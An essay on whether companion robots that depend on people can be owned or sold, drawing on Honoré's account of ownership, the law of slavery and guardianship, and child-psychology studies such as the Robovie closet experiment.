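# Can a machine that depends on people have a right not to be owned or sold? Intuitions, evidence and arguments

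## What it means to own a being that depends on others

An artificial companion is a robot or computer program made to keep a person company, such as a robot pet, a humanoid robot or a chat companion. People buy these companions, give them as presents, resell them and throw them away, as they do with other household goods. Many of the machines also talk and store what their users told them, and some people have begun to ask whether anyone ought to own them. Others think people may own and sell a machine that cannot keep itself running, earn a living or go where it likes. Critics reply that infants have the same limits and nobody may own an infant.

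Suppose someone owns a companion robot that holds conversations and refers back to earlier ones. It cannot put itself on its charger, leave the house or earn money. The owner is moving to a smaller flat and wants to sell the robot. We can't tell from this description whether the robot makes choices of its own.

Someone who thinks that the robot's limits justify the sale reasons roughly as follows. Each step can fail.

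1. *The robot cannot stay running, move about or work without help.* This is a factual claim, and a small change of design can make it false, since a docking station lets a robot recharge alone. The claim also mixes limits of the machine with limits that people impose. A robot without legs and a robot behind a locked door both stay in the house.
2. *So it is not autonomous.* The step fails if "autonomous" means able to make one's own choices. A patient on a ventilator cannot breathe unaided and may still refuse an operation.
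3. *So it has no right not to be owned.* The step needs a further premise, that only autonomous beings can have such a right. A newborn can neither look after itself nor make considered choices, and nobody may own a newborn.
4. *So its owner may sell it.* Even if the robot has no claim of its own, other people may have one, such as a second person who paid half the price. A person can also own a thing without being free to sell it. Britain bans most trade in ivory, and people who already own ivory ornaments may keep them.

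A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion. Perhaps the owner is allowed to sell the robot because nothing can go well or badly for it, in which case the charger is irrelevant.

### The parts of ownership

Many lawyers divide ownership into parts, whereas the inference treats it as a single relation that either holds or does not. The best-known division comes from "Ownership" (1961), an essay by the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré. *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on ownership, legal causation and Roman law. Honoré listed eleven "incidents" of ownership. The table uses seven of them to compare the robot's owner with people who have charge of a living being. Its explanations of the incidents are close to a restatement on the website of the Ames Foundation, a legal-history body at Harvard, and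 its last column follows English law.

| Part of ownership | Owner of the robot | Owner of a pet | Parent or guardian of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession: physical control, to the exclusion of others | Yes | Yes | In part: decides where the child lives, often jointly with another parent |
| Use: employing the thing for one's own ends | Yes | Yes, within animal-welfare law | No |
| Management: deciding who else may use it, and how | Yes | Yes, within animal-welfare law | No, but chooses who looks after the child |
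| Income: keeping what it brings in | Yes | Yes, for example the price of a litter | No: receives the child's property for the child |
| Capital: selling, giving away or destroying it | Yes | May sell it, give it away or have it put down humanely | No |
| Transmissibility: leaving it to an heir | Yes | Yes | No, but may name a guardian in a will |
| Absence of term: holding it with no end date | Yes | Yes | No: the authority ends when the child comes of age |

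Honoré's remaining incidents are security against expropriation, a duty not to use the thing harmfully, the risk of losing it to creditors, and residuarity, which means that full control returns to the owner when a lesser right over the thing, such as a lease, ends.

Philosophers of property disagree about how far this division goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) contrasts the "bundle of rights" account, which it credits to Honoré, with later writers who treat ownership as one substantial relation between a person and a thing. Even philosophers who accept the bundle account usually give some rights more weight, above all the right to exclude other people. If ownership is a bundle, legislators could take away the owner's power to sell the robot or erase its memory and leave the other powers in place, and we can ask separately whether anyone should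 have each power. But if ownership is one relation, removing some powers still leaves the question of whether anyone should stand in that relation to the robot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow concept of property, which covers only things that someone can physically possess, from a broader one that covers any right that can pass to another person. A chat companion without a body falls outside the narrow concept. Its user typically has an account with a company that controls the program, so the user may have little to sell, while the company could sell the whole service.

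### Ownership and guardianship

A kitten and a baby both need someone to feed them, but a pet owner has nearly everything listed in the table, while a parent has very little of it. Two differences explain most of this gap.

The first concerns whose interests count. An owner may decide for her own benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who owns a steel factory may close it in her own interest, even if the closure does grave damage to her employees and the town. A parent's authority is meant to serve the child. Under England's *Children Act 1989*, a court deciding any question about a child's upbringing must treat the child's welfare as its paramount consideration. In contested cases, it must also consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of the child's age and understanding. Parental authority extends to the child's property, but a guardian who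 collects money due to the child does so for the child's benefit.

Parental responsibility also differs from ownership because, under the *Children Act 1989*, a parent may not surrender or transfer any part of it. A parent may arrange for someone else to meet some or all of it, as when a grandmother takes the child for the summer, but remains answerable for any failure. A child with sufficient understanding can, with the court's permission, ask it to end the responsibility that an unmarried father has acquired. Property law gives the robot no comparable way to challenge its owner's title.

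Guardianship is authority over a dependent being that the holder must use for that being's good and cannot sell. Providing care is not enough to make an owner a guardian. The Code Noir, Louis XIV's 1685 edict on slavery in the French Empire, required masters to give enslaved people food and clothing, as Schwarz and Nicholson (2020) point out in *Collapsing the Boundaries Between De Jure and De Facto Slavery*. Yet its forty-fourth article classed the same people as movable property, stating "We declare Slaves to be movables" in a translation on the history site Canadian Mysteries.

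Some cases fall between the two arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the owner of a historic building who may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not knock it down. If public bodies took over enough of the other decisions, the "owner" would in effect be a steward. Animal-welfare law has moved pet owners a short way in that direction, and a law against neglecting or wiping companion robots would do something similar for machines. But a robot's owner could still sell it, and could do so just for the money.

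### Why a ban on sale leaves ownership in place

If a being has a right not to be owned, nobody may hold an owner's rights over it, whoever looks after it. A right not to be sold rules out only one of those rights, the right to sell it. If the robot's owner promised never to sell it, she could still shut it in a cupboard, hire it out to a café, leave it to a nephew or destroy it. A being that nobody may own can't rightfully be sold either, but people can own many things that they may not sell.

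The law of slavery depends on this distinction. Since 1926 international law has defined slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership", and according to the United Nations' page on the *Slavery Convention*, treaties of 1956 and 1998 carried this wording forward. Courts and campaigners have stretched the word "slavery" to cover many different things, and Allain and Hickey (2012) tried to recover its core meaning by reading the definition through property law. *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, issued the same year by the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, whose members included Allain, Hickey and Honoré, lists the powers of ownership. They include buying and selling a person, using a person, managing that use, profiting from it (for instance, by lending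 the person out or pledging the person as collateral), passing the person to an heir, and disposing of the person.

The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery treated possession as the basis of all these powers, and defined it as control over a person such as one might have over a thing. Someone with that control can exercise the other powers, and slavery can exist without a sale. The guidelines also repeat the treaty definition of serfdom, in which a tenant is bound by law, custom or agreement to live and labour on another person's land and is not free to change that status. A ban on selling serfs would not release them from this condition. The 1956 treaty covers parents who hand a child to someone else for exploitation "whether for reward or not".

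### Four capacities that the inference runs together

The claim that the robot cannot manage alone covers at least four capacities, and a being can have any one of them without having all the others.

Decision-making autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices and to refuse instructions. A prisoner in a locked cell has this capacity but lacks free movement, which is the ability to go where one chooses without being carried, confined or steered. A two-year-old running across a park has free movement until a parent stops her, but she lacks self-maintenance, which is the ability to keep oneself alive or operating without another's help. A mussel on a rock maintains itself by feeding from the tide, but it cannot do a job. A welding robot in a car factory can do a job but makes no choices of its own.

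Dependence here means being unable to maintain oneself. It can come from nature, as with an infant, from injury, as with the patient on the ventilator, or from design, as with the companion robot, whose manufacturer could have given it a charging dock and chose not to.

A being can work without earning a living. The companion robot already does a kind of work when it keeps someone company, and its owner could charge for it. It cannot earn a living partly because the law does not let it hold money. Human beings have been under similar laws. Schwarz and Nicholson note that pre-imperial China forbade enslaved people to own property, and a person under such a rule can work for a lifetime and still own nothing. Having an owner causes this kind of poverty, so it would be circular to use the poverty to justify ownership. It can also be circular to justify ownership by pointing to confinement, since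 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery lists restrictions on free movement among the possible signs that one person possesses another.

Distinguishing the capacities also matters when reading the research. Psychologists have tested fairly directly how a being's ability to make decisions affects what people think about owning it, but their evidence on physical dependence is mostly indirect. A finding about one can't be treated as a finding about the other.

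### Moral standing and self-ownership

The claim that owning the robot would wrong *the robot* assumes that it has moral standing, also called moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines this as mattering morally for one's own sake. The philosophical account *Moral Status* ties standing to interests, which a being has if things can go well or badly for it. On this account, cars and paintings lack standing because they have no interests. The robot's standing would then depend on whether it has interests, and neither its battery nor its lack of wages would settle that. Even standing may not be enough for a right not to be owned, since most people think that a dog matters for its own sake and that it is acceptable to own one.

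Infants are the test case because they have full moral status in most people's eyes yet depend almost completely on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people outside philosophy generally give infants the same moral status as adults, and someone can have that status while under another person's authority. For example, adults may overrule a seven-year-old for her own good in some matters. But according to the same entry, no existing theory fully explains why infants have this status and most animals do not. Comparing robots to infants therefore relies on a widely accepted judgment that philosophers have found hard to justify.

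Rules that protect a being do not always show that it has standing. Kant opposed cruelty to animals for the sake of people, because he thought cruel habits could spread to how people treat each other. Similarly, a ban on selling companion robots might exist to spare children who had grown attached to them, which would not imply that a sale wrongs the robots.

Some philosophers explain the wrong of owning people through self-ownership, the idea that people have the same rights over themselves that an owner has over a thing. Robert Nozick and other libertarians defended versions of it. On this view, a slaveholder takes what already belongs to the enslaved person. But a right not to be owned does not have to rest on self-ownership. Some defenders of self-ownership grant it only to beings that can set goals and form plans. Newborns cannot do this, yet hardly anyone concludes that they may be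 bought.

### Ownership in law, in people's judgment and in morality

Owning a machine raises three separate questions: whether the law treats it as property, whether people think someone owns it, and whether owning it is wrong.

The companion robot is an easy case in law. The buyer bought it from a shop, owns it as she owns her furniture, and may pass on her title. Courts have had more trouble with animals that cannot live at liberty. Legal status can also differ from how people live day to day. Schwarz and Nicholson discuss the copper miners of El Cobre in Cuba, whose slaveholder abandoned the area in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The miners supported themselves by farming, hunting and mining without supervision, but they were still slaves in law. Maintaining themselves and being largely independent in practice gave them no legal claim against the absent owner. Conversely, some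 people today control others as possessions in countries whose law does not recognise people as property.

Researchers can use interviews, experiments and surveys to find out what people think about owning machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that even young children understand property in everyday objects such as pens and clothes, so it makes sense to ask them who owns a robot. A child might say that it belongs to the family, to the company that built it, or to nobody. Such answers can show which features of a machine people think matter, but they cannot settle whether owning it is wrong, because whole societies have been mistaken about ownership before. According to Schwarz and Nicholson, the shift in public attitudes to transatlantic slavery was not complete until the twentieth century, long after enslaved people themselves had objected to it.

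## What children answered when asked whether a robot can be owned or sold

For *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children in Seattle to a talking humanoid robot called Robovie. The children watched an adult shut the robot in a closet while it protested, and the researchers then interviewed them. Only 14% said that a person cannot own Robovie, and 11% said that a person cannot sell it. But when the same children heard a story in which aliens sold the robot, 63% said that this was not all right. What we can conclude from these answers about owning machines depends largely on how we explain that difference.

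### The session with Robovie

The children were 9, 12 and 15 years old, with 15 boys and 15 girls at each age, and most were white. Each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, which engineers at a Japanese research institute had developed. The robot has two arms, a head and a wheeled base. A hidden operator controlled it over a wireless network, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". This let the operator make the robot do things it could not yet have done by itself and give every child nearly the same session.

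Robovie greeted the child, shook hands and explained the coral in an aquarium. It disagreed with the experimenter about where the coral came from, and she conceded. It asked the child to move a ball that blocked its path, praised the child's shoes but got the colour wrong, and played a guessing game. Then it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

During the next round of the game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter said Robovie was just a robot and the game did not matter to it. Robovie replied that the game did matter to it and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

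An interview of about 50 minutes followed. Most of the children said Robovie was intelligent (79%), had feelings (60%) and could be their friend (77%). Fourteen per cent called it a living being, 48% said it was not one, and 38% placed it in between or thought neither description fitted. Towards the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought someone at a computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Eighty-one per cent said no, so most of the answers came from children who believed Robovie was acting by itself.

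### The direct questions and the alien story

The interviewer asked the children "Can a person own Robovie?" and "Can a person sell Robovie?" The interviewer also asked whether Robovie should have a vote in US presidential elections, whether it should be paid if it taught people about coral all day, and whether it had been all right to put it in the closet.

The children then heard a story in which aliens land on an Earth without people and find Robovie. The aliens have never dealt with robots, so they leave it in a warehouse while they think about what to do. After two years they make it their maid. Later they stop liking it and sell it to other aliens on their home planet. In an alternative ending they crush it and recycle the material. At each step the interviewer asked whether what the aliens did was all right. Kahn and colleagues left people out of the story to find out whether children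 think robots matter independently of humans.

| Question, and the answer counted | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person own Robovie? "No" | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Can a person sell Robovie? "No" | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Should Robovie have a vote? "Yes" | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Should Robovie get pay for its work? "Yes" | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| Putting Robovie in the closet: "Not all right" | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
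| Aliens store Robovie in a warehouse: "Not all right" | 87% | 80% | 50% | 72% |
| Aliens make Robovie their maid: "Not all right" | 83% | 77% | 57% | 72% |
| Aliens sell Robovie: "Not all right" | 70% | 73% | 47% | 63% |
| Aliens crush Robovie: "Not all right" | 87% | 93% | 57% | 79% |

Each child makes up about three percentage points of an age group, so small differences between the ages mean little. For example, one 15-year-old (3%) said that a person cannot sell Robovie.

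For comparison, Kahn and colleagues also asked about putting a person or a broom in the closet. Nearly every child (98%) objected to putting a person there, and none objected to the broom. The researchers counted an answer as a moral judgment only if the child said the act was not all right, said the same about a country where people do it all the time, and gave a reason based on fairness or welfare. By that test, 31% made a moral judgment against putting Robovie in the closet, and 74% did so for a person.

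More children said Robovie should be paid or allowed to vote than said nobody could own or sell it, a statistically significant difference. At least a quarter of the children must have favoured paying Robovie without saying that nobody could own it. They may have seen no conflict between paying Robovie and owning it, and in law there need not be one, since an owner could pay a slave and still own them.

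The 14% and 11% count only children who clearly said no. *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2010) lists five options for classifying the answers to each of these questions: yes, no, in-between, "I don't know", and too little information to decide. An in-between answer stood even if the child leaned to one side when the interviewer pressed. The published percentages count in-between and undecided answers as not affirming that Robovie has the right in question, so the other 86% did not all say that a person can own Robovie.

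This matters a lot for ownership, because the manual's example of an in-between answer is the way parents "own" their child. A child who thought of Robovie's owner as something like a guardian would have been grouped with a child who thought of Robovie as furniture. The 2012 article does not report how many answers were in-between. The interviewer also asked whether, when it came to owning, Robovie was most like a human, a dog, a computer or a broom. The answers might have separated the two views, but the article does not report them.

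### Why 11% and 63% differ

At least about half of the children had not said that a person cannot sell Robovie, but objected when the aliens sold it. They probably took the two questions to be about different things, though they may have changed their minds.

One difference is the wording. "Can a person sell Robovie?" may be about what is possible or legal. A child who knows that shops sell robots could answer yes and still think it a shame. "Is it all right?" calls for a moral judgment. Kahn and colleagues' manual shows that the interviewer did not ask for reasons after the questions about owning and selling, so we cannot check which meaning the children had in mind. The interviewer did ask why after each alien question.

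A later study gives some reason to doubt that the wording explains the whole gap. For the doctoral dissertation *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) asked 120 children whether it was "all right or not all right" to own and sell a robot called Momo. Half were 8 or 9 years old and half were 14 or 15. Within each age group, half met Momo as a commercially available robot about 30 centimetres high, with a smartphone for a face, and the others met the same character on a phone in a stand. Momo had no hidden operator and often misunderstood what the children said. After about eight minutes, a visitor asked Momo the same question five times, got a wrong answer each time and hit it with a book. Momo showed a dazed face and reported that it had lost data.

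Six of the 120 children said that owning and selling Momo was not all right, and nine said that robots like Momo have a right not to be owned and sold. Both figures are far below 63%, even though the questions used moral wording. But Momo was a less impressive machine than Robovie, and nobody had shut it away while it pleaded. Shen also asked about owning and selling together, so children who objected only to selling could not say so separately. The comparison weakens the wording explanation but doesn't rule it out.

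The alien story also changes who is selling. When a person sells a robot, a child can assume that the person bought it first, but the aliens found Robovie and took it. Someone who thinks robots are ordinary property might still object, as they would if a stranger sold a bicycle found in an empty town. If some children reasoned this way, the 63% includes children who objected because the aliens didn't own Robovie, and their answers are not evidence of a belief that robots have a right not to be owned.

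Kahn and colleagues had removed the humans from the story to address a different ambiguity. In earlier research with a robot dog, children who said it was wrong to destroy the machine might only have been thinking of the waste. With nobody left on Earth to lose money or miss the robot, an objection is more likely to concern the robot itself. The children's other answers support this somewhat. They objected most to the aliens crushing Robovie (79%) and least to the aliens selling it. If they had cared only about whether the aliens had a claim to Robovie, they should have objected about equally to everything the aliens did.

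The children heard that the aliens had locked Robovie up and put it to work, and were now selling it because they no longer liked it. These details give children a reason to feel sorry for the robot, while the direct question about selling mentions no ill treatment. The interviewer had also called it "a pretend story", and condemning imaginary aliens is easier for a child than criticising the adults who run a laboratory.

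All 90 children answered both sets of questions, and no group heard a version in which only the wording or only the seller changed, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed. The results do suggest that asking about ownership as a whole can produce very different answers from asking about its parts. The aliens confine, use, sell and destroy the robot, all of which an owner may ordinarily do. Most children objected to each of these acts, although few had said that a person cannot own Robovie.

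### A robot that moved, spoke and objected

Robovie drove around the laboratory, contradicted an adult, said what it wanted and protested when it did not get it. But it needed a child to move the ball, and it could not stop the experimenter from leading it into the closet. Kahn and colleagues did not compare it with a robot that could not move or that depended on someone for its power.

Most of the children believed that nobody was controlling Robovie, and they had heard it refuse an instruction, but only about one in seven said that a person cannot own it. Apparent choices and refusals were evidently not enough to make most children deny ownership. The study had no second robot that obeyed quietly, so we can't tell whether they made any difference.

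Shen provides the only evidence on physical dependence, and it is only a hint. The robot version of Momo could roll about and dance, while the on-screen version sat in a stand and could not move at all. Children of both ages were more likely to see a moral wrong in hitting the robot than in hitting the on-screen character, but their answers about owning and selling did not differ significantly between the two. So few children objected to ownership in either case that the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Shen did not tell anyone that Momo needed care.

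Shen's comparisons with other beings are more informative. Every child who answered said that it was not all right to own and sell a human. Six children said this about a pet, the same number as for Momo, although nearly all the children thought it wrong to hit a pet. Children can therefore accept that someone may own a being and still think that people can wrong it. Shen did not ask about infants, so the comparison does not include a human who depends on others.

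To explain the pattern, Shen draws on research that divides children's ideas about rights into nurturance rights, which are claims to care and protection, and self-determination rights, which are claims to control one's own life. Shen puts freedom from ownership among the self-determination rights, which almost no child gave to Momo. Freedom from experiments could belong to either type, because an experiment can hurt someone or be done without their consent. Among the younger children who met the robot, 69% said that it had a right not to be experimented on, compared with 3% of the older ones. Shen suggests that the younger children were thinking about harm and the older ones about control.

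Shen arrived at this interpretation after seeing the answers, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, a robot's need for care might lead children to think that people should protect it, but not that it should have no owner. The interpretation would also explain why a child could pity Robovie in the closet and still accept that someone owned it.

### How answers change with age

Kahn and colleagues added up the answers to 14 moral questions, including all those in the table. On average, the 9-year-olds affirmed Robovie's standing on 8.3 of them, the 12-year-olds on 8.9 and the 15-year-olds on 5.6. The 15-year-olds scored below both younger groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Support for the vote fell earlier, from 53% at age 9 to 27% at age 12. The answers on ownership show no clear trend because so few children of any age said no.

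Shen found that concern about harm fell more steeply with age. The dissertation used much the same strict test of moral judgment as the closet study, but it also accepted reasons that referred to the robot's emotions, including programmed ones. By that test, 93% of the younger children and 43% of the older ones judged it morally wrong to hit the robot. For the character on the screen, the figures were 47% and 17%. The older children condemned hitting a human or a pet about as often as the younger ones did, so the difference was not due to a greater tolerance of hitting in general. Shen also could not explain it by the children's experience with phones, computers or robots.

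Of the 30 teenagers who met the robot, 27 said that hitting it was not all right, but only 13 passed the strict test, which excluded reasons that concerned only other people. For example, a teenager who says "don't hit it, it's hers" is objecting on behalf of the robot's owner. This is another reason to be careful with the 63% in the alien story, which counts objections made for any reason.

The third study, *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025), covers younger children and adults. Its four experiments involved 415 children and 156 adults in total, and none included questions about ownership. In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard that someone had pushed over and insulted a character called Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, children rated the harm at 2.78 for the boy, 2.40 for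 the robot and 2.04 for the bear. The difference between the boy and the robot was not statistically significant. Adults who heard the same stories rated the harm at 2.27 for the boy and 0.76 for the robot, about the same as for the bear.

In the next experiment, 148 children aged 5 to 10 said whether it was okay to treat each character in this way. The older the children were, the more acceptable they found mistreating the robot compared with the boy, and the less they believed that the robot could feel anything. Beliefs about whether a character could feel hunger or fear predicted these judgments better than beliefs about whether it could control itself and tell right from wrong. Adults showed a similar pattern, giving the robot 1.79 out of 3 for abilities such as planning and self-control but only 0.34 for feelings, and they thought that it suffered little. Planning and self-control are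 not quite the same as making one's own choices, but the results suggest that people can credit a robot with something like a capacity to decide and still show little concern for it.

The last experiment gave 151 children, again aged 5 to 10, four tokens each, which they could either give away or keep and exchange for a prize. Older children gave the robot less, relative to what they gave the boy, than younger children did. But some children gave tokens to a rock. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that the youngest may have been playing along, and that being watched by an experimenter may have made the children more generous. They also used still pictures instead of a real robot, and all their participants lived in the United States or Canada.

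The objection that children were only pretending is weaker for the Robovie study. Kahn and colleagues point out that the children had met an actual robot and kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. Some may still have answered out of politeness, since the robot had just hugged them.

All three studies found less concern for robots among older participants, although the timing differed. Reinecke and colleagues found a decline between the ages of 5 and 10, while Kahn and colleagues found no overall difference between 9 and 12. The studies used different robots and questions, and none followed the same children over time. Kahn and colleagues had no adult group and wondered whether adolescents might be the most sceptical age group. The adults in the later study were at least as doubtful about robots' feelings as the oldest children there,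 which gives no sign that concern returns in adulthood. But Kahn and Shen interviewed their participants before conversational programs such as ChatGPT were common, and Reinecke and colleagues caution that children may judge a chatbot without a body differently from a humanoid robot.

Children accept that people own robots before this decline begins, so the decline cannot explain why they accept it. Of the 30 younger children who met Shen's robot, 28 judged that hitting it was morally wrong, but only two said it was not all right to own and sell it.

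## The reasons children gave: need, work, movement and will

After most of the questions about how people or aliens should treat Robovie, the interviewer asked the children why. Kahn and colleagues quoted some of the answers in their coding manual. In these examples, children who thought Robovie had few needs mainly used that as a reason not to pay it. When children talked about selling it or forcing it to work, they spoke more of freedom, will and feelings. In the quoted answers that clearly concern the sale, no child said the aliens could sell Robovie because it could not look after itself, earn money or move about.

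### How the researchers classified reasons

The interviews ran to about 1,800 single-spaced pages of transcript. Six researchers met frequently over six to eight months, read parts aloud and worked out what kind of reason each child was giving. They began with categories drawn from moral philosophy and earlier manuals, and changed them when the answers did not fit. One child called something wrong "because it's mean", which suggested a category for welfare. Another said that Robovie had felt sad and scared, so the researchers added a subcategory for psychological welfare and then looked for reasons about physical and material welfare. They developed the categories from half of the interviews and applied them to all of the interviews.

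A coded reason is a child's statement that a researcher has matched to one of these categories. The manual has six main groups: what kind of thing Robovie is, its mental states, its social relationships, conventions, morality, and the child's own interests. Within each group a child could affirm something ("he has feelings too") or deny it. The researchers counted only reasons that supported the child's answer, and one answer could receive several codes. A second coder recoded 24 of the interviews, and Kahn and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of .76 for reasons and .84 for answers, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

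The manual has no category for dependence. A remark that Robovie needs only electricity comes under "artificial", and one that it has no use for money may come under material welfare or under what Robovie is able to do. The children's reasons about need, work, movement and will are therefore spread across several parts of the manual.

The examples also lack frequencies, ages and participant numbers. One child may account for several of them, and a single reply, which calls Robovie "a creation made by humans which is marketed and sold", appears under four headings. Many examples omit the question, although the wording often makes it clear. Because the researchers coded no reasons for the direct questions about owning and selling, nearly everything the children say about a sale comes from the alien story. Kahn and colleagues report how common the main reasons were only for the closet. The figure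 for appeals to welfare was 50% for Robovie and 55% for a person, and for appeals to fairness it was 35% and 10%.

### Need and support

When asked about paying Robovie for teaching people about coral all day, one child said that it had no family to support and added, "He's supported by the people who like build him." Another said that "he has everything that he needs to survive". Kahn and colleagues give five examples of children citing a lack of material need, and all five concern pay or money.

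The first child describes Robovie's dependence quite accurately, since Robovie lives on what its makers provide, but concludes only that Robovie doesn't need a wage. Employers don't normally withhold a teacher's salary because the teacher has a rich husband, so the child seems to be thinking of pay as an allowance, given according to need. Parents also give their children allowances, so the same reasoning would apply if Robovie had a guardian rather than an owner.

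Two children thought that whether Robovie should be paid depended on circumstances. One pointed out that Robovie has no house or family and does not eat, but said that people should pay it if technology advances and it comes to need things it can only get with money. The other imagined that if there were more robots like Robovie, companies would offer them repairs and upgrades, which would give Robovie "a goal to work for". On this view, a robot could use its wages to maintain itself.

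The interview steered children towards this subject, because questions about money naturally lead to talk about what money is for. The interviewer also asked whether it would be all right not to pay Robovie if it wanted to buy an aquarium. One child replied that Robovie should have a right to the aquarium if it was "dying to have" one, while others thought that people could buy the aquarium themselves. The interviewer never asked whether Robovie's needs mattered to the sale, so their absence from the printed reasons about selling is only weak evidence that children thought them irrelevant.

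Refusing to pay Robovie is also weak evidence about whether someone may own it. Kahn and colleagues based the questions about pay and voting on the position of prisoners, who keep basic rights such as the right to life but may lose the vote and fair pay for their work. Few people would conclude from those losses that prisoners may be sold.

Need could also count in Robovie's favour. Two children treated its need for company as a reason to look after it better. One said, "He needs to interact with people so I don't think that's ok", and the other said, "he needs someone to play with". The manual does not include the questions, but both children seem to be objecting to shutting Robovie away.

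### Work

Robovie had just taught the children about coral, so they knew it could do something useful, but some still denied that it had earned anything. When asked whether it should be paid, one child answered, "No because it's not choosing to do that." Another said it was not really working and that "he can't make his own decisions once he gets the money". A third pointed out that computers often work all day without pay.

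The first of these replies could mean either that Robovie was forced to work or that it cannot choose at all. Someone who is forced to work has grounds for complaint, but is still owed wages. The reply therefore supports the child's conclusion only if it has the second meaning. The argument then depends on whether Robovie has a will, rather than on whether it can do a job.

Other children appealed to what Robovie was for. One thought that because humans had built it, "his existence should be payment enough". Parents could say the same to a child, but most people would not think it justified unpaid labour. Another child said that robots "are not built for their voting". But one child used purpose to protect Robovie, saying that "he probably wasn't made to be somebody's servant". In all these arguments, how others may treat the machine depends on what its maker intended, and the children disagreed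 about what that was.

Children who favoured paying Robovie often compared it with a human worker. One argued that people would pay a human and that Robovie was "doing the exact same stuff as one of us". For this child, the work was enough to justify pay, whatever Robovie needed.

When the aliens made Robovie their maid, the children's reasons were more about Robovie being forced to work. "If he doesn't want to do that then they shouldn't force him", said one. Another thought Robovie was unsuited to service because "maids usually take commands" and Robovie had struggled with the command to go into the closet. But one child thought the arrangement would be fine if someone had programmed Robovie to enjoy that sort of work.

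### Movement

One child rejected a sale because "Robovie should be able to go where he wants and not be sold". Of all the printed reasons, this one comes closest to linking free movement with a right not to be owned. The child's "should" makes this a claim about what others owe Robovie. Robovie could have such a claim even if it needed help to get anywhere, just as a person who cannot walk may still object to being locked in.

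Children gave similar reasons about other parts of the alien story. One said that "he should be free and he should be able to explore", and another objected to the warehouse because Robovie likes to go outside. A third child thought that Robovie was used to Earth and "probably didn't want to go to a green martian land". This last objection is to moving Robovie against its wishes, so an owner could meet it by letting Robovie stay where it was.

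A few children cited Robovie's limited movement as a reason to deny it something. One said it should not vote, at least for now, because it does not "go out and explore the world" and hears only what people say in the office or at home. Movement matters here because a voter needs to know about other people's lives. Another said that "he can't really go out on the street, buy something", apparently as a reason not to pay it. Neither child was talking about ownership. Robovie's ignorance of the outside world was also partly due to the researchers, who kept it in a laboratory.

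Children who wanted Robovie to move about did not always want it to be free. One child thought working as a maid might be all right because Robovie could "go around and see stuff" instead of sitting in the warehouse, even though the aliens would still be in charge of it.

### Will and programming

Children cited lack of will in a wider range of arguments than need, work or movement. They used it to argue against paying Robovie or letting it vote, and to defend putting it in the closet. It is also the only one of the four among the published reasons for allowing the sale. One child who accepted the sale said that Robovie had no "will or emotions or a mind" of its own, had no soul, and was just a big lump of metal.

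That answer combines several reasons. Another child who saw nothing wrong with trading a robot mentioned only feelings, saying "you're not hurting anyone with real feelings". We can't tell whether the first child would have given the same verdict on a robot that made its own decisions but felt nothing. Reinecke and colleagues found that older children tended to deny that robots have feelings and also granted them less moral standing, although the experiments were not about selling robots. The robot's lack of emotions may therefore have mattered to the first child as well as its lack of will.

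Most of the children believed that nobody was controlling Robovie, but not everyone thought this meant it had a will. One child argued that Robovie had no real will and would not mind the closet, because people had put it together and programmed everything into it. Another thought that a future robot could become advanced enough to have "free thought" and would then have a right to vote, but that Robovie had not reached that point.

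One child drew the fullest contrast between people and robots when explaining why nobody should put a person in a closet. The child said that others ultimately control a robot, but a person "is not ultimately, or should not ultimately be controlled by others". The mid-sentence correction from "is not" to "should not" matters because the fact that people control a robot doesn't settle whether they should.

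Children drew different conclusions from the fact that a robot was programmed. Several dismissed Robovie's protests for that reason. The child who accepted the maid's work if Robovie was programmed to like it believed that the robot could enjoy things, and treated enjoyment as enough to establish consent. In Shen's study, a 14-year-old discussing hitting Momo argued that a robot whose code makes it feel sad is "still sad", even if something is forcing it to react that way. A 15-year-old said that once the programmer had finished, "the robot has control over it at that point". These teenagers were discussing harm, not ownership, but their answers show that children can know a machine is programmed and still credit it with feelings or some control of its own.

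### Manufacture, sale and slavery

Some children reasoned from the fact that people make robots. One argued that making Robovie gave people the power to destroy it: "We built him so we deserve to keep him alive or not". Another called it a "consumer item". The child who described Robovie as a creation that people market and sell was denying that it had the rights of people in America, probably in answer to the question about voting. This would be circular as an argument about ownership, because whether anyone may sell Robovie is the point in dispute.

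Some of the printed objections to the aliens' sale would apply to anyone owning Robovie, while others concern only this sale or these sellers. The table lists them with three reasons for allowing the sale. The last column shows what each reason implies, which the interviewer did not ask the children to work out.

| Reason | Was the sale all right? | Does the reason also count against owning Robovie? |
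|---|---|---|
| It is just like slavery | No | Yes |
| It is like selling a human | No | Yes |
| Robovie has equal rights, and the aliens do not sell each other | No | Yes |
| Robovie should be able to go where it wants | No | Yes, if its owner would control where it goes |
| Robovie may have become attached to the aliens who first had it | No | No, it favours staying with them |
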